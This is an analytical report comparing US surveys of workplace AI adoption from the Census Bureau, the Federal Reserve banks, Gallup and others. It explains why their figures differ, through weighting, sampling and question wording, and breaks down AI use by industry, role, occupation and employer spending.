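The figure has since risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census data, lists 17.5% and 18.2% for the two periods that overlap with Gallup's February survey, and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

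The Census Bureau divides its sample into six groups and surveys a different one every two weeks, so small changes between consecutive figures mean little. Use appeared to fall from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February, but the group surveyed in February had also reported low use twelve weeks earlier, at 17.3%. Allen averages four surveys at a time to smooth out differences between groups.

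Surveys of executives give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty in November 2025 and received 1,032 responses. Allen reports that 78% of the labor force worked at firms using some form of AI, and 54% at firms using large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

The CFO Survey, which the Atlanta and Richmond Feds run with Duke University, gives about 58%. John Haltiwanger, a University of Maryland economist, cites that figure in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), an interview about his work with the Census Bureau. The survey's main wave ran from November 11 to December 16, 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). With additional panels, it covered 734 senior financial executives, according to its researchers' article on the website of RIETI, a Japanese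 research institute.

The New York Fed surveys businesses in New York and northern New Jersey every August about their use of AI over the previous six months. In 2026, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used it, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The Census figure for all American firms that August was about 23%. The New York Fed asks about a longer period than the Census does, which should raise its figures, but it leaves out firms that used AI only to search for information, which should lower them.

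Payment records give another high figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, when the Census figure was about 24%. But the data come from customers of Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, and these customers are probably more eager to adopt new software than most businesses. The data also miss firms that use only free tools.

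### Three figures from one economy

Much of the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers comes from what researchers count. A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use AI, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers, so it gives the share of workers whose firm uses AI.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 firms have 5 workers each and 10 have 500 each. Of the small firms, 10% use AI, as do 80% of the large ones.

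| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Workers | 450 | 5,000 | 5,450 |
| Firms using AI | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Workers at firms using AI | 45 | 4,000 | 4,045 |

The firm-weighted rate is 17%, because 17 of the 100 firms use AI. The employment-weighted rate is 74%, because those 17 firms employ 4,045 of the 5,450 workers. Nearly all of those 4,045 work at the eight large firms that use AI.

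Neither rate shows how many workers use AI. Suppose that 55% of workers at the adopting firms use it, and 10% of workers at the other firms use it on their own initiative. That makes about 2,225 users at the adopting firms and 140 at the others, or 43% of all workers. The example's three results are all correct, and they are close to the Census Bureau's 18%, the Atlanta Fed's 78% and the Real-Time Population Survey's 41%.

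Sampling can produce another figure. If a researcher interviewed ten small firms and ten large ones and counted each firm once, 45% of them would be using AI. That figure would differ from both the share of all firms that use AI and the share of workers at such firms, because large firms make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the economy's firms.

Real surveys differ in this way too. Allen gives the distribution of American firms and jobs by firm size, and the mix of firms that answered two of the surveys:

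| Number of employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of Census responses | Share of Atlanta Fed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 90% | 38% |
| 50–99 | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| 100–249 | 2% | 10% | 3% | 20% |
| 250 or more | 1% | 56% | 2% | 27% |

Responses to the Census survey roughly match the population of firms, while responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey are much closer to the distribution of jobs. The CFO Survey also leans towards larger firms. Its median firm has 118 employees, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, while Haltiwanger notes that the median American firm has fewer than five.

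### How much weighting explains

Allen concludes that the biggest reason the figures differ is probably that the surveys use different samples and count different things. A later Census study can be used to check how much of the difference weighting alone explains.

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses, from roughly 10% of the businesses approached. It reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting by employment therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

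The effect is smaller in practice because the gap between large and small firms is narrower than the eightfold difference in the invented example. In the same Census data, 30% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 17% of those with fewer than 20 (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*).

Weighting also changes the Atlanta Fed's results only modestly. If every firm in its sample counts equally, 69.4% use AI instead of 78%, and 46.4% use large language models instead of 54%. Most of the difference from the Census figure remains without weighting.

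Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, thinks the surveys differ because they cover different mixes of firms. When he and his colleagues look at larger firms in the industries that use AI most, they find AI use rates of 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on how they divide the data. He says that when they used a mix of firm sizes and industries similar to that in the Atlanta and Richmond Fed surveys, they got very similar numbers.

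The mix of firms explains the CFO Survey's 58% more convincingly than the Atlanta Fed's 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives rates of 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, and 60% to 70% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's figure is higher, even though it is an estimate for the whole labor force and more than a third of the firms that answered had fewer than 50 employees. So the mix of firms can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the difference must come from the questions, the people who answered them, or AI users being more willing to take part.

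Gallup provides a third estimate of the share of workers whose employer uses AI. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% of employees said their organization had integrated AI. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" worked for such an organization, the total would be only 59%. "Integrated" suggests more than a few people trying out a chatbot, so Gallup's figure should be lower than the Atlanta Fed's, but that wording alone seems unlikely to account for a gap of at least 19 points. The true share is probably between the Census Bureau's 32% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%, and these surveys don't narrow it down much further.

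In the Census results, Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. That 41% includes everyone at a firm where anyone uses AI, so it matches the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey only by coincidence. For 41% of all workers to be users, practically everyone at those firms would have to use AI.

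The Census Bureau's lower figures from businesses and the higher figures from surveys of workers are very unlikely to both be accurate. Among firms using AI in the New York Fed's regional surveys, the median share of workers who used it was 17% at service firms and 7% at manufacturers. Either many businesses fail to report their workers' use of AI to the Census Bureau, or workers overstate their own use. The Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks, but that can't account for much of the gap, since 35% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI in the past week alone.

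Allen doubts that AI use hidden from employers is still a major reason for the differences, because the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey report so much use. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Census survey, whose respondents report far less. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of them said they did not know whether their business used AI. If large businesses gave this answer more often than small ones, which seems plausible, the employment-weighted figure would leave out a good deal of use.

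### Changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. When the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

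That jump is not evidence of growth. Reported use roughly doubled between the Census figures from summer 2025 and those from 2026, mostly because the question changed. In Allen's figures, the new question raised reported use by 159% in manufacturing, where a lot of AI use is presumably in the office and not on the production line, but by only 47% in professional services.

The old wording misled researchers. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI, while the Census figure for firms was 5% to 7%, and several early papers concluded that firms were adopting AI much more slowly than their workers. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the gap came mostly from how the surveys measured AI use. They point to a survey of firms in the European Union, where the share using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

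If the same relationship held in the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, 34% would have used it for any purpose. Only half that share said they did when asked the new question. The economists suggest that part of the remaining gap arises because the European survey asks firms about eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition, whereas the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples.

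The same explanation may apply to the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Its survey lists seven categories of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing using machine learning. A manager who doesn't think of the company's forecasting software as AI could still recognize it in the list. Counting only large language models lowers the figure by 24 points, so asking about any AI rather than generative AI makes a large difference in surveys of firms. It seems to make less difference in surveys of workers. Gallup's figure for any AI is only five to eight points above the Real-Time Population Survey's for generative AI, and much of that gap probably comes from occasional users.

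In October 2026, the Census Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order. The Bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes all three versions of the question and asks whether the new term will affect the results.

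The new wording has so far had little visible effect on the share of firms that answer yes. That share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording, then rose to 25.0%. It is more informative to compare each group of firms with its own result twelve weeks earlier. The share rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two groups to see the new wording, and by 2.1 and 3.1 points in the last two to see the old wording. But more firms now answer that they do not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

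### Pressure to report AI use

Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate. Allen suggests that the pressure on firms has reversed over the past few years. When chatbots were new, companies worried about security, so their representatives may have been reluctant to admit to using them. Now senior leaders may feel they should be able to say they are using AI to make their company more efficient.

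This would raise the figures in the Atlanta Fed and CFO surveys most, because senior leaders answer them. Nobody has measured the size of the effect, and Allen says it needs more research. Executives could also report more use because they know more about it. Allen notes that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who worked with the Atlanta Fed's data, argue in *Firm Data on AI* that executives are in the best position to say whether their firm uses AI.

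Executives probably know more than anyone else about company-wide projects, but they may know less about what individual employees do. An executive who has approved one small trial can truthfully say that the firm uses AI, so a high adoption rate among firms can go with quite light use. In surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

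### Which survey to use

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of the labor force that uses generative AI at work. Gallup's series is better for measuring the use of any kind of AI. It is also better for comparisons with 2023, because the Real-Time Population Survey only began asking about AI in August 2024.

| Question | Best source | Latest figure |
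|---|---|---|
| How many employees use any AI at work, at least a few times a year? | Gallup | 53%, August 2026 |
| How many workers use generative AI for their job? | Real-Time Population Survey | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
| How many workers use chatbots for work tasks? | Pew | 38%, February 2026 |
| How many businesses use AI? | Census Bureau | 25.0%, two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| How many workers have an employer that uses AI? | Census Bureau and Atlanta Fed, as a range | 32% to 78%, winter of 2025–26 |

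Either Gallup or the Real-Time Population Survey is a suitable source for daily AI use, because the two surveys agreed in the only quarter for which this report has both figures.

Allen treats the Atlanta Fed's 78% as a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work. That is reasonable for tools that employers provide, because many people at firms that use AI have no access to it themselves. It is less reliable as a limit on all access, because employees of firms that have never adopted AI can still use a free chatbot on their phones.

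## Which workers use AI

AI use at work varies widely by industry, between office jobs and other jobs, and between leaders and their employees. Many of the figures come from the surveys just before and after February's, so they describe the same period but don't exactly match February's 50%.

### Industries

Kemp gives total use by industry for the fourth quarter of 2025, and Gallup gives daily use for August 2026.

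| Industry | Total use, Q4 2025 | Daily use, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 44% |
| Finance | 64% | 29% |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | 8–17% |
| Professional services | 62% | 24% |
| K-12 education | 56% | 8–17% |
| Community or social services, government, healthcare, manufacturing | about 41–43% each | 8–17% |
| Retail | 33% | 8–17% |

Colleges and universities had about as many users as finance and professional services, but far fewer of their employees use AI every day.

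The technology industry's lead is largest in heavy use. In late 2025, its employees were 2.3 times as likely as retail employees to use AI at all, and about three times as likely to use it daily (31% versus 10%). Professional services had nearly twice retail's share of users, but users in the two industries seem to use AI at work about equally often, since about 58% in each were frequent users.

Daily AI use has grown most in industries where it was already common. Between late 2025 and August 2026, it rose by 13 percentage points in technology and eight in professional services, compared with four nationally.

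Makridis gives approximate February rates of frequent use for slightly different industry groups. About 60% of technology workers used AI frequently, as did 43% to 47% of those in consulting and in finance, insurance and real estate. The rate was about 30% in education, just under that in healthcare, 20% to 21% in retail and in industrial jobs, and 15% in hospitality. Frequent use in technology and finance had risen by nine or ten percentage points since the middle of 2025, while in hospitality it had hardly changed.

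### Remote-capable jobs

Gallup also asks employees whether they could reasonably do their job remotely, regardless of where they do it now. An accountant who commutes to an office every day has a remote-capable job, so the question mostly separates desk work from other work.

| Type of job | Total use, 2023 | Total use, Q4 2025 | Frequent use, 2023 | Frequent use, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
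| Remote-capable | 28% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Not remote-capable | 15% | 32% | 8% | 17% |

The gap in total AI use between people in remote-capable jobs and other workers grew from 13 percentage points in 2023 to 34 in late 2025. Use more than doubled in both groups, so the relative gap grew only slightly. People in remote-capable jobs were 1.9 times as likely as others to use AI in 2023 and 2.1 times as likely in late 2025.

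These two rates average to the national 46% only if about four in ten employees had remote-capable jobs. Those employees made up about six in ten AI users. The other four in ten users had jobs that can't be done remotely, such as nursing, sales or repair work.

An Ipsos survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative found a similar divide. Among white-collar workers, 54% used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers (*AI at Work*, 2026).

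### Leaders, managers and individual contributors

In the fourth quarter of 2025, 69% of leaders used AI at work, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of individual contributors, who neither lead nor manage. The table shows how frequent use has changed since 2023. The last column, for February 2026, covers only employees whose organizations had made AI tools available.

| Role | 2023 | Q4 2025 | May 2026 | February 2026, where the employer provides AI |
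|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 44% | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 15% | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 23% | 26% | 46% |

Gallup describes the gap in frequent AI use between leaders and individual contributors as widening. The gap grew from eight percentage points in 2023 to 25 in May 2026, but the ratio barely changed. Leaders were 1.9 times as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently in 2023 and 2.0 times as likely in May 2026.

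One possible explanation is that leaders are more likely to have AI tools. The last column partly tests this by leaving out people whose employers provide none. Among the rest, leaders were about 1.5 times as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently, so part of the relative difference may come from access. But the gap was still 21 points, as large as it had been among all employees a few months earlier, so employer-provided access can't be the whole explanation.

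This comparison may understate the gap because it relies on employees knowing what their employer provides. Gallup found that in 2025, 26% of individual contributors did not know whether their organization had adopted AI, compared with 7% of leaders. Individual contributors who do know are probably more interested in AI than those who don't, so 46% may be too high. An employer that provides AI also may not provide it to everyone. If a company buys licenses for its executives first, unequal access could still explain some of the remaining gap.

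Kemp attributes the differences mainly to leaders and managers doing more writing, planning and analysis at a desk. He says role alone doesn't explain who uses AI, and also points to managers' support and employees' doubts about its usefulness.

### Government and private employers

Government employees are about as likely to use AI as employees of private companies, but they use it less often. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports these shares for the fourth quarter of 2025:

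| Sector | Total use | Frequent use | Occasional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 43% | 21% | 22% |
| Private | 41% | 25% | 16% |

Both totals are below Gallup's 46% for all employees that quarter, just as Makridis's estimate for February is below Gallup's 50%. The comparison between the sectors is probably more reliable than either total.

A larger share of jobs are white-collar in the public sector than in the private sector, which raises the public sector's overall rate of AI use. If that rate is still only about the same as in the private sector, a government office worker is probably less likely to use AI than a private one. Makridis notes that federal agencies had stricter rules on AI until recently.

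In February, about 29% of private-sector workers used AI frequently, according to Makridis's study of the panel. The rate was nearly as high in non-profits, and it was roughly 25% among federal, state and local government workers.

### How much the job explains

Industry and role are broad categories. Programmers and receptionists at a technology company both count as technology employees. The economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey have measured use in much more detail. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 responses from workers.

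Respondents entered their job title, and the survey showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from a government database. They selected the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample. However, the results match government surveys on several characteristics that the researchers did not adjust for, such as how long people have been with their employer.

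In about 80% of occupations, weighted by number of workers, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But in about 60% of occupations, fewer than half used it, and in only about 16% did more than 70% use it. The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
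| Software developers | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 11% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |

Rates of AI use are lower for single tasks than for occupations. The highest, for reading documents to gather technical information, was 61%, and fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above 50%. An occupation can reach 80% because anyone who uses AI for at least one task counts as a user, and different people use it for different tasks.

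Some figures for individual occupations are uncertain because the researchers include any occupation with at least 20 responses. With 20 responses, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 points, even for a random sample. That may be why 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers appear as users. Bick and colleagues suggest that occupations with surprisingly high use tend to give workers more autonomy, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation for these two.

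The study also tests exposure scores, which are researchers' predictions of how much AI could affect each occupation or task. They are often used to forecast which jobs AI will change. The best of the six scores explained 53% of the variation in AI use between occupations, and the worst explained almost none. For tasks, the best explained 44%.

The scores were most clearly wrong about clerical work. Based on one widely used score, 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries should have been using generative AI, but only 8% and 17% were. The researchers suggest that rigid procedures, confidential data and a lack of technical skills or incentives hold these workers back. Makridis finds a similar pattern in Gallup's panel. In February, the percentage of office and administrative workers who used AI frequently was only in the low 20s, compared with about 44% in business and finance occupations,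 although both groups work mostly at desks.

Occupation is a much weaker guide to what any one person does. It explained about 18% of the variation between individual workers, and the exposure scores explained 8% or 9%. These figures understate occupation's importance. By the same measure, Gallup's division between remote-capable and other jobs would explain only about 11%, even though two-thirds of people in remote-capable jobs use AI, compared with a third of people in other jobs. The figure is so low because AI use still varies widely within each group.

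Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others with the same tasks use it for none. The task itself explained 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised the explained share only to 13%, but allowing for consistent differences between individuals raised it to 44%.

The 44% doesn't show that personality is decisive, because it includes the effects of a person's employer, manager and access to software, which are also the same across all their tasks. Some respondents may also simply tick more boxes than others.

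Bick and colleagues think part of the difference comes from learning. Once people know how to use AI for one task, trying it on others takes less effort. Among current users, those who had been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. That could just mean that enthusiasts start earlier, so the researchers also looked at workers' other tasks. People were more likely to use AI for a given task if AI use was common for the other tasks they did. This is better evidence, but an employer that buys a chatbot subscription for one task also makes it available for the rest, which would produce the same pattern without anyone learning much.

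### Pay and job quality

AI users tend to have higher incomes. In Makridis's data for February, nearly 46% of workers in households earning $180,000 or more used AI frequently, compared with about 19% of those in households earning less than $48,000. In 2023, about 8% to 11% of workers in most income groups did. Age and sex make less difference. After allowing for education and some other characteristics, men were two or three percentage points more likely than women to use AI frequently, and workers were about four points less likely to do so than those 20 years younger.

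In October 2026, Gallup and its partners published a broader comparison, *The American Job Quality Study*. They surveyed more than 17,000 workers and classed 41% as having "quality jobs", based on pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to develop, a say in decisions, and control over schedules and workload. Of employees who used AI at least weekly, 52% had quality jobs, compared with 32% of those who never used it.

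*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the same study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. If all these figures describe roughly the same group of workers, about 36% of people in quality jobs used AI weekly, compared with 23% of everyone else. About half of occasional users, who used AI less than weekly, would also have had quality jobs. That is nearly the same share as among weekly users, so job quality would differ mainly between people who use AI and people who don't.

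The summary of *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) describes AI users as more likely to "already" hold quality jobs. That is probably right, because few people can have got a better job by using a chatbot. But the comparison of 52% with 32% comes from a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether the AI use or the quality job came first. Some of the difference also follows from the definition of a quality job, which includes having a say in how an employer introduces technology. People who have that say can more easily get the AI tools they want and ignore the ones they don't.

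## Employer spending, available tools and actual use

Commentators often contrast heavy spending on AI with modest use of it. Jones (2026) writes in *Why your employees aren’t using AI* that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI for their workforces while adoption lags. Semafor published the article on the same day as Gallup's February results. Gallup's tracking page similarly contrasts the 49% of organizations that have begun integrating AI with the 32% of employees who use it regularly.

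Gallup's survey measures how many employees use AI and asks whether they think their employer has integrated it. It has no data on what technology companies spend on data centers or what ordinary employers spend on AI for their staff, two amounts that are easily confused with each other and with employee use.

### Capital spending by technology companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.3% of US GDP, according to Allen. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 forecasts that the same companies, except Oracle, have given and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five technology giants.

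Much of this money pays for data centers and their chips, which the companies use to train AI models and run services for businesses and consumers worldwide. American employees who use AI at work are only some of the customers, so Gallup's figures provide very little evidence about whether the investment will pay off.

### What employers spend on AI for their staff

The best figures for ordinary employers come from a March 2026 survey of business executives, reported in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Executives gave their firm's AI spending for 2025 and expected spending for 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support. The average, weighted by employment, was $1,358 per employee in 2025 and an expected $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees gives a rough total of $280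 billion.

Adding this total to the technology companies' capital spending would count some of the money twice, because employers pay part of the $280 billion to those same companies for services that run in their data centers.

The average is also far from typical. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top 10% expected to spend at least $2,800. The average would have been $3,108 if the researchers had not capped the most extreme answers. A budget of $200 per employee is less than $17 a month, which is not enough to buy everyone a $20 monthly chatbot subscription.

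Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing. The gap in AI use was proportionally much smaller. In late 2025, 62% of employees in professional and business services used AI, compared with a little over 40% in manufacturing. Part of the extra money probably pays for heavier use and for background systems, which Gallup's question mostly doesn't measure.

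Based on Gallup's May 2026 figures, average spending works out to about $4,000 for each employee who uses AI and $6,900 for each frequent user. These amounts are high mostly because of the few firms that spend the most. At $200 per employee, the same calculation gives about $385 per user and $670 per frequent user.

Employer spending on AI has not clearly grown faster than use. Barrero and colleagues' figures imply an increase in spending of about 52% between 2025 and 2026. The share of employees who use AI frequently rose by 58% between May 2025 and May 2026, from 19% to 30%, and by 39% between the two August surveys. The 2026 spending figure is for planned spending, and the actual amount could be quite different.

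Many employers can offer AI without spending much. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond surveys firms in its region, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026) reports that 70% of these firms gave employees access to AI tools in December 2025, including 40% that provided only public tools, such as chatbots anyone can use, and 13% that provided their own tools and banned public ones.

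In *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District*, Ngo and Waddell (2026) report that by June 2026, employees at 89% of firms had access to AI tools for at least one regular task. Among firms whose capital investment had grown over the past year, however, 40% put none of it into AI and another 30% put in less than a tenth. The survey covered just over 250 firms, and the low shares partly reflect accounting, because some firms treat AI subscriptions as running costs. One computer services firm in South Carolina said its licenses cost little compared with its capital spending, but its staff were putting a lot of time into developing AI tools. Surveys of spending can easily miss this investment of staff time.

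The claim that 95% of companies' AI projects fail comes from research by a group called MIT NANDA and concerns financial returns, not use. Kemp, in the earlier Gallup article *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, cites the same research for the finding that only 5% of organizations see a measurable return on generative AI. Makridis explains that the evidence came from more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. These were not a representative sample. A company whose entire staff used a chatbot every day could be among the 95% if it had not measured any effect on its profits.

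### How many employees say their employer has adopted AI

The table compares the share of employees who say their organization has integrated AI with AI use in the same surveys.

| Survey | Employer has integrated AI | Total use | Frequent use | Total use minus employer integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 37% | 45% | 23% | 8 points |
| November 2025 | 38% | 46% | 26% | 8 points |
| February 2026 | 41% | 50% | 28% | 9 points |
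| May 2026 | 47% | 52% | 30% | 5 points |
| August 2026 | 49% | 53% | 32% | 4 points |

Employers' integration of AI rose by 11 points between November 2025 and August 2026, while total use by employees rose by seven and frequent use by six, so employers seem to have been catching up with their employees.

The largest increase, six points, came between February and May. In both surveys, about one employee in five did not know whether their employer had integrated AI. Kemp argues that employers must have adopted more AI, because greater awareness alone would have reduced the share who didn't know. This is plausible but not conclusive, because some employees may have wrongly answered "no" in February and then learned about tools their employer already had. That would raise the share answering "yes" without changing the share who didn't know.

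The series starts in August 2025, when Gallup first offered "don't know" as an answer. Kemp reports that when employees had to choose between yes and no, 33% said yes in May 2024 and 44% in May 2025. Because the answer options changed, the drop to 37% in August 2025 does not show that employers abandoned AI.

The change gives some idea of how unsure employees had been guessing. Between May and August 2025, the share answering "yes" fell by seven points and the share answering "no" fell by 16, from 56% to 40%. If adoption stayed the same, employees who didn't know had guessed "no" about twice as often as "yes". Adoption probably grew a little that summer, which would mean their guesses were more evenly split.

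Gallup's statement that "49% of U.S. organizations" have begun integrating AI is wrong, because the 49% is a share of employees. The share of organizations is probably much lower, since it was about 25% in the Census Bureau's autumn 2026 data on firms.

In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 49% of employees said their employer had integrated AI to any extent, while 32% said they used it at least a few times a week. This gap depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. If we include everyone who uses it at least a few times a year, the share of users rises to 53%, above the share who said their employer had integrated it.

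Employers have been slower to explain what they want from AI. In August 2026, 26% of employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating it. Even if all of them worked for organizations that had integrated AI, they would make up only about 53% of the employees in those organizations. Makridis reported the same 26% in a paper dated April, so the share may not have grown much while adoption was rising.

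### How much frequent use comes from adopting organizations

Gallup's articles do not say how many of February's frequent users worked for organizations that had integrated AI, but other figures allow an estimate.

Where employers make AI tools available, Kemp's rates of frequent use range from 46% for individual contributors to 67% for leaders. An estimate of the overall rate depends on the share of employees in each role. It would be about 49% if 70% were individual contributors, 20% managers or project managers and 10% leaders.

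A second estimate uses manager support. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 36% of employees in adopting organizations strongly agreed in May that their manager supported AI use, up four points from the first quarter. The early 2026 figure was therefore about 32%. Of those who strongly agreed, 78% used AI frequently, compared with 44% of the rest. Weighting the two groups by size gives a frequent-use rate of about 55% in adopting organizations.

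The table shows what each rate would mean for everyone else. It also includes 46%, because the overall rate can't be lower than the rate for individual contributors.

| Assumed frequent use in adopting organizations | Contribution to the national 28% | Frequent use among all other employees |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 19 points | 15% |
| 50% | 20.5 points | 13% |
| 55% | 22.5 points | 9% |

If half of the employees in adopting organizations use AI frequently, they account for 20.5 of the 28 percentage points (0.50 × 41). The other 7.5 points come from the remaining 59% of employees, so about 13% of that group must use AI frequently (7.5 ÷ 59).

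These estimates depend on the organizations that "make AI tools available" being the same ones that employees say have integrated AI. Gallup seems to use the two descriptions interchangeably. The estimates also depend on employees' answers being accurate, but some of the one in five who don't know whether their employer has integrated AI must work for one that has. Frequent use at organizations that have not actually adopted AI could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

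Under any of these assumptions, employees are at least three times as likely to use AI frequently if they know their employer has integrated it. The claim that employees don't use the AI their employers provide is about half right, since roughly half of them use AI at least a few times a week and the rest use it less often or not at all.

Growth since February is also consistent with employers' tools increasing use. By August, the share of employees in adopting organizations had risen by eight points. If frequent use among those additional employees had risen from 13% to 50%, the national rate would have risen by about three points; it rose by four. But the figures would also fit if employers had bought AI tools because their staff were already using AI.

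### Use without the employer's tools or approval

Some employees use AI without knowing of any adoption by their employer. In February, the share of employees who used AI was nine percentage points higher than the share who said their organization had adopted it. Even if everyone in the adopting organizations had used AI, nearly one user in five would have worked for an employer that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. The true share is higher because many people in adopting organizations don't use AI.

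This minimum fell to 4% of the workforce in August (last column of the earlier table). Actual use outside adopting organizations may have fallen less, or not at all, since the minimum falls when more employers adopt AI, even if people's habits stay the same.

Kemp also inferred from the August 2025 survey that some employees were using personal AI tools or were unaware of their organization's AI strategy. He based this on the 23% who didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI, which was less than the 45% who used AI but almost the same as the share who used it frequently. That comparison is weak evidence because the people who didn't know may not have been AI users. The eight-point difference between the share of employees who used AI and the share who said their employer had integrated it is better evidence.

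Neither calculation shows how many employees use AI against their employer's wishes. Some employees who use AI but don't report that their employer has adopted it will simply not know that it has. Others will be allowed to use public tools at an organization they wouldn't describe as having integrated AI. A commercial real estate firm in North Carolina told the Richmond Fed that it was just starting to let employees download Claude and Copilot for project analysis. Its employees could reasonably tell Gallup either that the firm had integrated AI or that it hadn't.

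*AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence on who pays. It reports on a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. Epoch AI asked employed people who had used AI in the past week whether they used it mainly for work or for personal tasks.

| Type of access | Used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks |
|---|---|
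| Free version | 38% |
| Subscription they paid for themselves | 58% |
| Subscription their employer paid for | 76% |

Many people therefore use AI for work without their employer paying for it. The 38% of free users excludes those who sometimes use AI for work but use it more for personal tasks. An employer that doesn't pay for a tool may still approve of its use. One employer may encourage its staff to use a free chatbot, while another may forbid its staff to put company data into a subscription they bought themselves.

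These figures also do not prove that a paid subscription makes people use AI more for work. Epoch AI points out that workers who reach the limits of a free version may buy a subscription or ask their employer for one, so heavy use at work may be what leads to the subscription.

Kemp's earlier article reports that 16% of people who don't use AI gave lack of access as their main reason. Buying more tools would probably bring in some new users, but most non-users seem to have other main reasons.

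### What goes with frequent use where AI is available

In organizations that make AI available, frequent use varies with what employees think of the tools and the support they get. For each of four statements, Gallup compares employees who strongly agree with those who don't.

| Statement | Frequent use among those who strongly agree | Frequent use among the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes they use | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
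| Their manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| Their organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% | 28 points |
| Their organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

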